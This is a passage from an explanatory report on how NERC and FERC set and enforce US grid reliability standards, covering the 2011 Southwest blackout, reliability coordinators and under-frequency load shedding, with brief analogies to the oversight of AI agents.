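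A standards body for agent networks would also need to decide, before its first contested vote, whether the companies that run the agents can vote down a limit that their government overseer has ordered. If they can, the overseer's orders are in effect advice. But the companies know things about their systems that the overseer doesn't, and a body that ignored their votes would have trouble getting their help. Under the grid's rules, the industry can shape a required standard but not veto it. NERC and FERC took four years from Order No. 693 to put that arrangement in writing.

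### Rules for data centers

FERC and NERC are now using this process to write rules for data centers, after several grid disturbances in which large computing sites suddenly cut their demand. In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider reforming how large loads connect to the grid. NERC, which was already studying the risks, told FERC in March 2026 that it would speed up its work and file the first of these standards by December 31.

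FERC made that plan an obligation on July 16. In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), FERC supported NERC's work but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", so it adopted NERC's own date as the deadline. NERC said the order was consistent with what it was already doing, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

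The order is much less prescriptive than the ones that caused the 2010 dispute. It covers "computational loads", which NERC's proposal defines as power demand from information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. FERC told NERC to address the risks of connecting these loads and to give priority to measures that would reduce known risks soon, but it did not list the provisions it wanted. It also let NERC work in phases and said it did not expect the second-phase plan to foresee everything.

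NERC had to decide which data centers to cover, which required changing its rules of procedure as well as writing new standards. Its first draft, posted on April 1, proposed a single new category of registered entity. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), the category would cover loads of at least 20 megawatts that connected at 60 kilovolts and included more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The last condition was meant to exclude factories and other large customers with a small server room.

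NERC took comments and posted a revised version on August 19. The revision split the category into one for owners and one for operators, and raised the thresholds (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The rules would now apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

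The higher thresholds spare smaller sites the cost of compliance, but they fit poorly with NERC's (2026) reason for the first draft, which was the aggregate effect of these loads. Many sites just under 50 megawatts could still disconnect together. NERC can register companies below the thresholds, but this would help only if it had already identified the risky group. A rule for AI agents that covered only the largest operators could likewise miss thousands of small ones running the same model.

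The standards themselves went to the industry for comment and a vote that closed on September 18. NERC proposed three new ones:

- CLO-001, on connecting a computational load, studying its effects and supplying data for models of the grid
- CLO-002, on operating data and communications
- CLO-003, on coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances

It also proposed changes to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. The package passed its final ballot in mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). It still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC.

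*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. That was at least a month before the deadline. NERC's board has to approve standards before they go to FERC, according to Texas RE's (2026) guide to the process, so the board must have approved the proposal earlier than planned. A timeline that PJM (2026) presented in July had scheduled board adoption for December, after another round of industry comment.

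The work took about eight months from the authorization request in March to the filing, compared with the average of almost two years that FERC criticized in 2010. NERC saved some of that time by leaving further standards to the second phase. It also had a self-imposed deadline and a FERC order that gave it strong reason to meet that deadline.

The data center rules are also less clearly a form of self-regulation. In 2007 the companies that had helped write the standards were mostly the ones that had to follow them. Data center owners had no registration category of their own when this project began, and much of the expertise in NERC's process belongs to the utilities that supply them. Large electricity users have only one of the ballot's ten segments. Utilities have good reason to want strict rules for customers whose equipment can disturb the grid, but less reason to worry about what those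 rules cost the customers.

FERC has the same choices now as in 2007, and judging by its record, it is more likely to approve the standards and order changes than to send them back. NERC could make those changes in the second phase.

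## How NERC enforces its standards

Once FERC approves a standard, the six regional entities must check whether the companies on NERC's list obey it. The penalty for a violation can exceed a million dollars a day, but usually the company fixes the problem and pays nothing.

### From a self-report to a penalty

A regional entity learns of most violations from companies' own reports or from audits. It then works out how long each violation lasted, how much risk it posed and what the company has done to fix it. In the more serious cases the two sides nearly always negotiate a settlement, though the company has a right to a hearing. NERC files the result with FERC as a "notice of penalty", together with the record of the case.

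Under section 215, the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after that filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, or send the case back to NERC.

The penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC can fine a company or restrict what it does on the grid. FERC can also penalize a company directly, and it can order compliance when a company is about to break a standard.

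When FERC wrote its first rules for the system in 2006, it capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day. The cap now rises with inflation. In January 2025 FERC raised it from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648, and the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still showed the 2025 figures in August 2026. The most that a company could owe is:

M = c × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here c is the cap, n is the number of violations, and each d is the number of days one violation lasted. A single 30-day violation could cost about $47.5 million.

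Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. NERC and the regional entities calculate them from two ratings. The violation risk factor measures how much harm breaking a requirement could do to the grid, and the violation severity level measures how far the company fell short of it.

Certrec's *Cooperative Energy Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6; Received $20,000 Penalty* describes a typical small case from May 2025. Cooperative Energy, a utility in the Southeast, had used the wrong factor for one piece of equipment, so it rated a line at 273 megavolt-amperes instead of the correct 223. It could therefore have overloaded the line by about 22 percent. The company reported the mistake itself and paid $20,000.

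### Two large penalties and a dispute over names

FERC and NERC both used their penalty powers in the $25 million settlement over a blackout in Florida. On February 26, 2008, an engineer at Florida Power & Light turned off two layers of relay protection while troubleshooting a faulty switch at a substation near Miami. With that protection off, a short circuit was not isolated quickly, and the disturbance spread. Customers lost about 3,650 megawatts of supply. After a joint investigation by FERC and NERC, the company agreed in October 2009 to pay $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and to spend $5 million on reliability improvements.

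In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. It rated only 13 of the violations as serious individually but concluded that all 127 together posed a serious risk. NERC withheld the company's name, saying that publishing it could help attackers choose a target. Reporters soon identified the company as Duke Energy.

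Consumer advocates argued that customers and state regulators could not hold a utility to account without knowing which one had broken the rules. Their case was reasonable, especially for violations the company had already fixed. In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in which NERC would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty, but keep the technical details secret. After utilities objected, the staffs decided in September 2020 to keep these filings entirely confidential.

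FERC's 2006 rules already allowed secrecy where publication could endanger the grid's security, as First and Faugust note. But the exception now covers a large part of NERC's enforcement. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 instances of noncompliance in 2025. The most frequently violated standard outside cybersecurity, which covers the maintenance of protective equipment, accounted for 89.

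### A full file for every violation

NERC and the regional entities at first treated minor and serious violations much alike. Auditors checked companies with the same function against the same standards, whatever their size or importance to the grid. FERC also wanted every violation reported promptly. Some companies had asked to report only violations that materially affected reliability, but FERC replied in 2006 that this distinction would be "ultimately subjective" and would send the wrong signal.

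Each case produced a lot of paperwork. Even a minimal-risk violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, a second document restating its terms, the original report or audit finding, a plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had carried it out. In 2008 FERC added to the work by deciding to review settlements as closely as other penalties. It also asked for the exact number of days each violation had lasted.

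Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the regional entities could not keep up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC a single filing with 564 older, relatively minor violations by 140 companies. It proposed no fine for 541 of them and fines totaling $91,000 for the other 23. FERC accepted the filing and said that the record for each case should be proportional to the case's complexity and importance. It later suggested that NERC use a process for small cases like the one for parking or speeding tickets.

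NERC took several attempts to find a format that worked. It tried a short "administrative citation" in 2011 but abandoned it after a few months because too few violations qualified. That September it introduced Find, Fix, Track and Report, under which a regional entity records a minimal-risk violation and its repair in a spreadsheet. FERC accepted the method in 2012 on condition that NERC set clear criteria, publish the entries and verify the repairs. In 2013 FERC also let NERC use it for some moderate-risk violations, but refused to drop the requirement that a senior company officer attest to the repair.

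In 2014 NERC extended the idea to the whole program, including audits. Regional entities would assess the risk that each company posed to the grid and decide what to audit accordingly. NERC also proposed two new ways to handle minor violations:

- A compliance exception is a minimal-risk violation that the company corrects without a penalty or a formal enforcement action.
- Under self-logging, a company with good management practices keeps its own list of minimal-risk violations and repairs instead of filing a separate report on each. The regional entity presumes that the items on the list are compliance exceptions.

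The result is a system with three main levels of enforcement.

| Treatment | Violations covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | Recorded and fixed, with no penalty |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal risk and some moderate risk | Recorded and fixed, with no penalty |
| Notice of penalty | More serious or unsuitable for the other two | Filed with FERC, usually after a settlement, with or without a fine |

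### What FERC refused to give up

NERC sent FERC its 2014 plan for information only, because it believed its existing rules allowed the changes. FERC disagreed. In a February 2015 order, it supported the move to risk-based enforcement but required NERC to write the new system into its rules of procedure and to seek approval for significant changes.

NERC had planned to keep compliance exceptions unpublished, arguing that publishing trivial violations helped nobody and diverted staff from other work. FERC rejected the plan because publication would educate the industry and make NERC easier to oversee. FERC also required a formal review of a company's internal controls (its procedures for finding and correcting its own mistakes) before the company could log its own violations. If a company repeated a violation, the regional entity had to consider whether the company still deserved the lighter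 treatment.

In 2017 NERC asked FERC for permission to stop publishing self-logged violations and to treat some moderate-risk violations as compliance exceptions. FERC refused both requests. On the first, it had already considered the argument that minor cases distract the public from serious ones, and saw no reason to change its mind. On the second, it said the response to a violation should reflect whether its risk was minimal, moderate or serious.

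NERC tried a larger set of changes in 2021, and FERC's order the following year approved some of them but refused the ones that would have weakened its oversight:

- NERC wanted to end the monthly submission of compliance exceptions and have NERC and FERC review samples instead. FERC found that this would remove much of NERC's enforcement from its review.
- NERC wanted to exempt self-logged violations from the usual deadlines for review and reporting to FERC. FERC said that its regulations required prompt reports of all violations.
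- NERC wanted to end the minimum audit frequency for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. FERC said that this was inconsistent with its requirement for rigorous audits, and that a proposal to keep evidence for less time made the problem worse.

FERC was right to keep the fixed audits, because the organizations in the third request run the grid in real time, as FirstEnergy and MISO did in 2003. The case against sampling is less obvious. A sample is a poor way to notice that many companies have made the same uncommon mistake, although a good one can show how often regional entities misjudge a case.

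This would matter even more for AI agents, because many companies may run the same model. A supervisor that saw only each company's serious failures might never notice that small failures at different companies were related. But a supervisor that collected the small failures too would receive far more reports than the 1,200 that overwhelmed the grid's regional entities in 2008, so the companies would need to log failures in a common format that software could search.

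According to First and Faugust, NERC has not proposed another reduction in oversight since 2022. In late 2024 it told FERC that it would still submit every minimal-risk violation, but in a shorter form. It also announced an "abeyance period" for some new standards, during which companies can share problems without fear of being found in violation. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) describes standard codes for the causes of violations, which should make it easier to find patterns across companies.

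### What the recent figures show

RTO Insider reported that NERC's backlog of violations fell by nearly half in 2025. ReliabilityFirst's *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026) gives more detail for one regional entity, whose territory includes the part of Ohio where the 2003 blackout began.

| Year | Violations received | Violations processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 412 | 362 |
| 2022 | 532 | 371 |
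| 2023 | 391 | 408 |
| 2024 | 372 | 420 |
| 2025 | 475 | 489 |
| 2026, to July 23 | 251 | 301 |

Companies reported or logged most of the 2026 violations themselves. ReliabilityFirst handled about 78 percent of the violations it processed that year as compliance exceptions or through Find, Fix, Track and Report. At most about 22 percent therefore led to a notice of penalty, and the share that led to a fine may be smaller.

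Cases have also moved faster. ReliabilityFirst closed 228 cases in less than 180 days between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 37 in the previous three years. It processed 790 violations in the later period, so many probably took longer than 180 days, although one case can include several violations. In 2013, the average age of a violation across all the regional entities was 11.2 months.

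Some violations go beyond paperwork. ReliabilityFirst's list of current concerns includes trees that touch power lines or grow too close to them, inaccurate line ratings, and poorly coordinated protective equipment. All three were issues in the 2003 blackout, and companies still violate the binding standards that now cover them.

### Good compliance or a lenient enforcer

Companies rarely fight a penalty. First and Faugust write that the contested cases before NERC "can be counted on two hands". Between 2011 and 2020, NERC published 1,025 violations in a shortened, spreadsheet form of the notice of penalty, and only 44 had no settlement. FERC has fully reviewed disputed facts just once, in a 2015 case where it upheld a $52,000 penalty.

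These numbers are weak evidence of whether the penalties are right. Contesting a $20,000 fine would probably cost a company more than that in legal fees, so it has good reason to settle even if it disagrees with the finding. Few companies would contest a fair penalty either, and even fewer one that was too low.

The small number of penalties is more informative. If most companies comply well, most violations should be minor, and audits by someone other than the regional entities should find few serious problems. FERC's staff conduct such audits of cybersecurity. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* reports that most of the procedures the staff examined met the standards, though the staff found some possible violations and security risks. FERC published lessons from another round in 2026. These results support the view that most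 companies comply well, but they cover only one group of standards and the companies that FERC chose to audit.

Enforcement may also be lenient. The regional entities judge how risky a violation was, which largely determines whether the company faces a penalty, and section 215 allows industry representatives to sit on their boards. Three of the seven members of ReliabilityFirst's compliance committee come from the industry, including one from FirstEnergy and one from MISO, two of the organizations that broke NERC's rules in 2003. The committee discusses confidential enforcement matters, although the agenda lists them for information and discussion, not for a decision. NERC is supposed to guard against bias by auditing the regional entities, but FERC found in 2021 that NERC had failed to complete those audits.

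FERC staff provide a further check by reviewing the notices of penalty that NERC files each month and a sample of the minor cases each year. This makes it harder for a regional entity to hide a serious violation among the minor ones, but the staff still depend largely on records that the company and the regional entity prepared.

Some of the leniency is deliberate. If every report brought a large fine, companies would have less reason to report their own mistakes, and regional entities would lose their main source of information. The arrangement is sensible for small mistakes that a company has noticed and fixed, but it does much less about mistakes the company has missed. For example, FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms were broken, so they could not have reported the failure.

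The available figures are stronger evidence for leniency toward minor violations than for leniency toward serious ones or for good compliance overall. Better evidence would show whether dangerous problems are found and fixed sooner under risk-based enforcement. FERC said in 2014 that it was difficult to gauge how much Find, Fix, Track and Report directly benefited reliability. In 2015 it asked for measures of improvement, such as how quickly companies detect and repair minor violations, and in 2024 it again ordered NERC to develop better measures.

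One measure NERC (2025) proposed in response compares the number of violations submitted each year with the number processed. It would show whether the backlog is growing, but a regional entity could score well on it just by being lenient with everyone.

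## Reliability coordinators and authority in real time

Enforcement cases take months, which is too slow to stop a cascading failure that can be over in minutes. NERC cannot step in during one, because it runs no control room and has no power to start a generator or switch off a line. That authority belongs to the reliability coordinators, which monitor many utilities' systems at once and give orders to the companies that run them. Coordinators must also follow NERC's standards, and FERC and NERC can penalize one that fails to do its job, as they did after a 2011 blackout in the Southwest.

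### What a coordinator sees

Sensors at substations and power plants send voltages, power flows and switch positions to the control room. These readings feed a state estimator and a program called real-time contingency analysis, which tests possible failures. MISO had trouble with both programs in 2003. Real-time contingency analysis can also rank the failures, suggest remedies and sound an alarm. Coordinators also study the conditions they expect the next day.

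FERC and NERC (2012) also describe phasor measurement units, newer devices that take up to 30 readings a second and stamp them with satellite time, so engineers can compare distant parts of a grid at the same instant. The devices helped investigators reconstruct the Southwest blackout, but the control rooms involved were not yet using them to watch the grid.

Coordinators check the system against operating limits, such as the maximum flow on a group of lines. Some limits matter more because exceeding them could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. NERC calls these interconnection reliability operating limits. Each has a maximum time, Tv, for which operators may let the system exceed it:

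Tv ≤ 30 minutes

If a failure would spread within seconds, Tv is practically zero, and only the precautions that N-1 requires can help.

The tools must also keep working in an emergency. NERC's standard IRO-002-5 requires coordinators to have monitoring systems with redundant infrastructure and to particularly emphasize alarm management.

### The duty to obey

A coordinator can have generators change their output, have a line switched or kept in service, and order a utility to cut off customers. It can also curtail power sales between areas through a procedure called transmission loading relief, the subject of FERC's *Order No. 713-A* (2009).

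The duty to follow these orders comes from NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017). It has three requirements:

- The coordinator must act to protect reliability in its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions.
- Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers must comply, unless they physically cannot or compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.
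- A company that cannot carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator as soon as it realizes this.

NERC proposed this standard in 2015 with a companion, TOP-001, which gives transmission operators similar authority within their own areas.

Instructions are binding on ordinary days as well as in emergencies. An earlier draft, NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2014), explains why, using the example of a decision to change the state of a line or leave it as it is. If the duty began only in an emergency, a company could delay by disputing whether there was one.

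A generator must follow an order even if it would lose money by doing so, because cost is not among the exceptions. The company has to decide on the spot whether an exception applies, and auditors can later check that decision against operator logs and voice recordings.

Companies that run AI agents would need to settle the same points before a failure, including who may order them to disconnect an agent and when they may refuse. If lost revenue were a valid reason to refuse, a company could refuse almost any order.

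### Eleven minutes in the Southwest

On the hot afternoon of September 8, 2011, a technician for the utility Arizona Public Service was isolating equipment at a substation near Yuma. While arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote a completion time on the wrong line of the instructions and then skipped two steps. Operating the next switch produced an electric arc, and at 15:27:39 protective equipment disconnected the 500-kilovolt line from Hassayampa to North Gila.

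This line carried power from Arizona toward San Diego. It had disconnected before, most recently in July, without starting a cascade, and under the N-1 criterion the grid should have survived its loss again. Most of its power shifted to five lines that entered the San Diego area from the north, beside the San Onofre nuclear plant. The rest went through smaller systems in between, including one run by the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in California's southeastern desert.

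An automatic scheme at San Onofre was set to disconnect all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. FERC and NERC reconstructed how the current rose.

| Time | Event | Current on the five lines afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Hassayampa-North Gila line disconnects | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Two Imperial transformers start to disconnect, less than a second apart | 6,600 |
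| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer disconnects, and the utility starts to lose customers | About 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant disconnect in and around Yuma | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line in southern Imperial disconnects, so the area there draws its power through San Diego | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme shuts down 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
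| 15:38:02 | The same scheme cuts the line between San Diego and Imperial | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects the five lines | None |

San Diego, Yuma and the northern part of Baja California were now an island with far too little generation. Automatic load shedding did not stabilize it, and it had collapsed by 15:38:38. The blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers, counted by meter. According to FERC (2015), more than 5 million people lost power, some for as long as 12 hours.

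The scheme that shut down the Mexican generators was supposed to protect one transformer, which was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating at the time. FERC and NERC's simulation showed that if the scheme had cut the line without first shutting down the generators, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps. San Diego would probably have kept its power.

### What each control room missed

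Forty-four minutes before the first line failed, Imperial's contingency analysis showed that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other until it disconnected as well. The program had no audible alarm, and the operator did not have the results on the screen. Imperial had seen similar results on other days that summer and had relied on starting extra generators after a failure. Even the fastest of these needed about ten minutes, but the transformers disconnected within 40 seconds.

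The neighbors knew little about each other's systems:

- Imperial saw its own flows change but could not see that the Arizona line had failed. Its view ended one or two connection points beyond its border.
- The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which manages most of the state's high-voltage grid, could not see that Imperial's transformers had disconnected.
- Arizona Public Service did not have a working state estimator or contingency analysis. It relied on a manual of failures that its engineers had studied in advance.
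- The Western Area Power Administration, a federal power agency, had lost its contingency analysis by the time the first line failed. It didn't tell the coordinator, whose own program was showing problems on the agency's system.

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the reliability coordinator for the whole Western Interconnection, had a much wider view. Its operators received alarms for both the Arizona line and Imperial's transformers. They promptly called Arizona Public Service, which said it could restore the line within minutes. This was wrong, because the two ends of the line had moved too far out of step to reconnect safely. The line returned to service two hours later. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015), nobody raised the problem on the call. WECC issued no orders during the 11 minutes.

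The coordinator had also not prepared for this failure. WECC's definition of protection schemes left out the one at San Onofre, so the coordinator had not studied that scheme and had no alarm to warn that the scheme was about to act. WECC also assumed that, under normal conditions, the West had no limits whose violation could cause a cascade. Imperial had predicted in its study for that day that losing the two transformers would overload the third, but the coordinator had not reviewed the study.

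More staff might have helped. WECC had four operators on duty, two in Washington State and two in Colorado, to oversee 37 balancing authorities and 53 transmission operators. As alarms multiplied, the operators responsible for studying the next failure had to stop that work to answer phones and watch the screens.

An order to disconnect customers was the most direct remedy left. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut about 240 megawatts of demand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The San Onofre scheme's threshold of 8,000 amps corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts, so cutting 240 megawatts would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps. By this rough calculation, the final current would have been about 8,080 amps, still slightly above the threshold. The coordinator would probably have needed to order other action as well, early enough for it to work.

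California ISO knew the five lines had exceeded their ordinary limit of 2,500 megawatts and believed it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow. To do so, it called on power plants that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start, without knowing how close the lines were to the automatic cutoff.

The coordinator had the legal power to give orders, but it didn't know which of the many alarms mattered or how much time remained. A coordinator for AI agents could have the same trouble if companies reported their agents' failures but not what would trigger their automatic cutoffs.

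### From one western coordinator to several

WECC was also the regional entity for the West, so it both enforced the rules and ran one of the most important operations they covered. The two functions had separate staff but reported to the same executives. After the blackout, WECC moved the coordinator into a new company, Peak Reliability, and kept the enforcement work. FERC gave final approval in February 2014.

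The 2015 settlement also added 61 full-time positions to the coordinator's staff, including 18 operators. Peak shared its next-day studies with utilities every day and added 239 automatic protection schemes to its contingency analysis. These changes addressed problems the investigation had found.

Peak lasted less than six years as coordinator. In January 2018 California ISO announced that it would leave and become a coordinator itself. Utility Dive reported that it was leaving because costs would rise if a group of utilities called Mountain West left Peak, as seemed likely, and because Peak had formed a partnership with PJM to offer market services. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a regional transmission organization from the central United States, announced a competing service in June. In July Peak decided to close, with what it called "overwhelming support" from the companies that funded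 it, according to Utility Dive.

Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, called the West's move to multiple reliability coordinators "probably the single largest risk of reliability in front of us". The plan Utility Dive described in 2019 had five coordinators: California ISO, SPP, the company Grid Force, and the Canadian operators BC Hydro and the Alberta Electric System Operator. The new coordinators took over in stages. California ISO's service, RC West, began in July with 17 organizations (California ISO, 2019). It soon covered 87 percent of electricity demand in the western United States. SPP started last, in December, according to NERC's *Reliability Milestone Reached in Transition to Multiple Reliability Coordinators* (2019).

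The West thus gave up most of the single wide-area view that a coordinator is supposed to provide. The 2011 blackout is only limited evidence against splitting the role, because the single coordinator had that view and still missed the danger. But with several coordinators, more of the grid lies near a boundary, where each coordinator depends on a neighbor's data.

### Who pays and who is liable

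WECC drew its funding from assessments on entities that included the utilities that serve customers. Under shared funding, when one large member leaves, the remaining members must cover the cost of the same control rooms, which gives them a reason to leave too. Peak's members faced this problem in 2018.

Western utilities can now choose between coordinators, which pressures each coordinator to control its costs. This competition could also make a coordinator reluctant to give a large customer an unwelcome order. NERC's standards limit that risk by requiring every coordinator to act when reliability is in danger, regardless of who funds it.

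FERC and NERC enforced this kind of duty in the 2015 settlement. Their staffs found that WECC had violated nine requirements, and WECC accepted a $16 million penalty without admitting or denying the violations. It paid $3 million in cash and received credit for $13 million of improvements. Utilities fund WECC, so their customers presumably bore much of the cost.

That case concerned a failure to act. The standards do not specify who compensates a utility or its customers for a mistaken order. That depends on contracts, the terms of service that grid operators file with regulators, and the courts. Penalties for inaction encourage a coordinator to give orders quickly, while the threat of damages encourages it to wait until it is sure. In a failure that lasts 11 minutes, waiting is often worse than giving a mistaken order.

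### Coordinators that also run markets

California ISO and SPP both run electricity markets, and a utility's choice of market can determine its choice of coordinator. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power and runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, proposed in March 2026 to join SPP's new western market. If it joined, it would also move from California ISO's coordinator to SPP's by April 2028 for consistency with its market policy, according to the agency's *BPA's Day-Ahead Market Readiness* (2026). SPP's coordinator served 13 western transmission operators at the time, according to SPP (2026), so Bonneville would be a significant addition.

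Combining the two jobs has practical advantages because a market operator already knows which generators are available and what they cost to run. In 2011, Arizona Public Service had trouble getting information about generator outages from other areas because of concerns about market rules and tariffs. A coordinator that also runs the market should have less trouble getting this information, at least inside its own territory.

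An order to protect the grid also changes who earns money. Cutting a sale or starting an expensive generator can hurt one company and help another, and a coordinator that wants more members for its market has a reason to keep its current members happy. This concern is about incentives, since no case of a coordinator changing an order to help its market came to light in the 2011 investigation or the later reorganization. WECC performed badly in 2011 even though it ran no market.

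Conflicts are most likely at the boundary between two coordinators, where one may see an emergency that the other disputes. In such a dispute, NERC's *Standard IRO-014-3* requires the coordinator that sees the emergency to draw up a plan, and the others affected to carry it out unless doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The rule is sensible because a needless order usually does less harm than a blackout, but it helps only if at least one coordinator has noticed the problem.

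## Load shedding, islanding and protection rules that contain failures

A reliability coordinator usually needs minutes to understand a problem and give an order. After a sudden loss of generation, a grid may have only a second or two before more equipment starts to shut down, so its last defenses are relays that disconnect customers, lines or generators automatically. NERC's standards govern how engineers choose many of these relays' settings.

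### How fast frequency falls

When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the generators, which slow down. The initial rate at which frequency falls is:

R = f₀ × D / (2 × H × S)

- R is the rate of fall, in hertz per second.
- f₀ is the normal frequency, in hertz.
- D is the deficit, or demand minus generation, in megawatts.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the energy stored in the spinning generators divided by their combined rating.
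- S is that combined rating, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt.

Suppose a region has separated from the rest of its interconnection. Its generators have a combined rating of 50,000 MVA and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and it is short by 5,000 megawatts:

R = 60 × 5,000 / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.75 hertz per second

Frequency falls to 59.3 hertz in about 0.9 seconds if nothing responds. Motors and governors slow the fall a little, but governors need several seconds to add much power.

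The same deficit does more harm in a smaller area, where S is lower. H also decreases when solar plants, wind farms and batteries replace spinning generators. These sources connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current, and they slow the fall in frequency only if their owners program them to.

A drop in frequency can also cause a further drop. Running a large turbine well below its normal speed can damage it, so its relays eventually disconnect it. That enlarges the generation deficit, and frequency falls faster. Texas came close to such a collapse in February 2021.

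### Disconnecting customers in steps

Under-frequency load shedding interrupts this process by disconnecting blocks of customers until demand matches supply again. NERC's current standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006-5), took effect in April 2021 and describes such programs as a last resort. Planning coordinators, the organizations that study an area's grid years ahead, design each program, and local utilities and transmission owners install the relays.

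The standard specifies a result and leaves the steps to the planners. They must simulate deficits of up to 25 percent, measured as:

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

In the simulation, frequency must stay above 58.0 hertz for the first two seconds. The limit then rises gradually to about 58.4 hertz after 10 seconds, and frequency must settle at 59.3 hertz or higher within a minute. Frequency also has an upper limit, because disconnecting too many customers leaves a surplus of power. The standard also limits the ratio of voltage to frequency, since a high ratio can damage generators and transformers.

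NERC's regional standard for the Northeast, PRC-006-NPCC-2, also titled *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, does prescribe the steps. Many western utilities follow one of two coordinated plans in WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025). Each cell below gives the frequency that triggers a block and the share of demand in that block.

| Block | Northeast, larger utilities | WECC plan | Western Power Pool plan |
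|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz, about 7% | 59.1 Hz, 5.3% | 59.3 Hz, 5.6% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz, about 7% | 58.9 Hz, 5.9% | 59.2 Hz, 5.6% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz, about 7% | 58.7 Hz, 6.5% | 59.0 Hz, 5.6% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz, about 7% | 58.5 Hz, 6.7% | 58.8 Hz, 5.6% |
| 5 | None | 58.3 Hz, 6.7% | 58.6 Hz, 5.6% |
| Total | About 28% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Extra block if frequency stays low | 2–3% | 6% | 6% |

The Northeast's relays and circuit breakers normally have 0.3 seconds to act. Suppose the region in the example had 50,000 megawatts of demand and used these settings. Frequency would pass 59.5 hertz after 0.67 seconds, and the first block of 3,500 megawatts would disconnect 0.3 seconds later. By then frequency would be below 59.3 hertz, so the second block would follow. The region would have disconnected 7,000 megawatts to cover a deficit of 5,000, and frequency would start to rise. Governors and motors would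 soften both the fall and the rise, but the calculation shows why a program needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

The percentages are approximate because the Northeast's rules measure them at each utility's annual peak, and the same circuits may carry a different share of demand on a spring night. Utilities with less than 100 megawatts of peak demand have few circuits to divide, so they use two larger blocks, or a single block of 28 to 50 percent if their peak is below 50 megawatts.

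A higher frequency trigger acts sooner but more often disconnects customers when the grid would have recovered anyway. Quebec kept a lower trigger because its planners found that raising a threshold from 59.0 to 59.3 hertz would cause frequent disconnections with no gain in reliability. The standard therefore lets frequency there settle at 59.0 hertz.

Relays can also act when the grid has no shortage. When a substation that supplies many electric motors loses power, the motors keep turning for a moment and generate a fading voltage whose frequency drops as they slow. A relay that measures only frequency would respond as if the whole grid were short of power. Planners in the Northeast therefore set a minimum voltage below which the relay must not act. If they set it too high, the relay would fail to act in a real emergency that also lowers voltage.

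### Islands and the simulations behind them

Load shedding has to work in whatever piece of the grid is left after lines disconnect. Planners must use past events and system studies to identify parts that might become islands, then test the load-shedding program in each one. They must also test it in islands that engineers have created on purpose. Engineers do this by opening selected lines before a disturbance can cross them, ideally at a boundary where each side has roughly enough generation for its own customers.

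NERC lets planning coordinators who share an island design one program together, study their programs jointly, or study the island separately. A coordinator who studies it separately and finds a weakness must send recommendations to the others, but this requirement does not oblige them to accept those recommendations. Coordinators must also give each other the data on their programs within 30 days of a request.

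The western grid has a scheme that opens the lines between its northern and southern halves. After the 2011 Southwest blackout, engineers listed 14 islands that might form, and in 2014 a WECC committee agreed that simulating only the northern and southern halves would be adequate. WECC's working group has found no other plausible island since, according to the *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026). However, this simplification leaves out islands like the one that formed around San Diego in 2011, which was far smaller than either half and collapsed despite load shedding.

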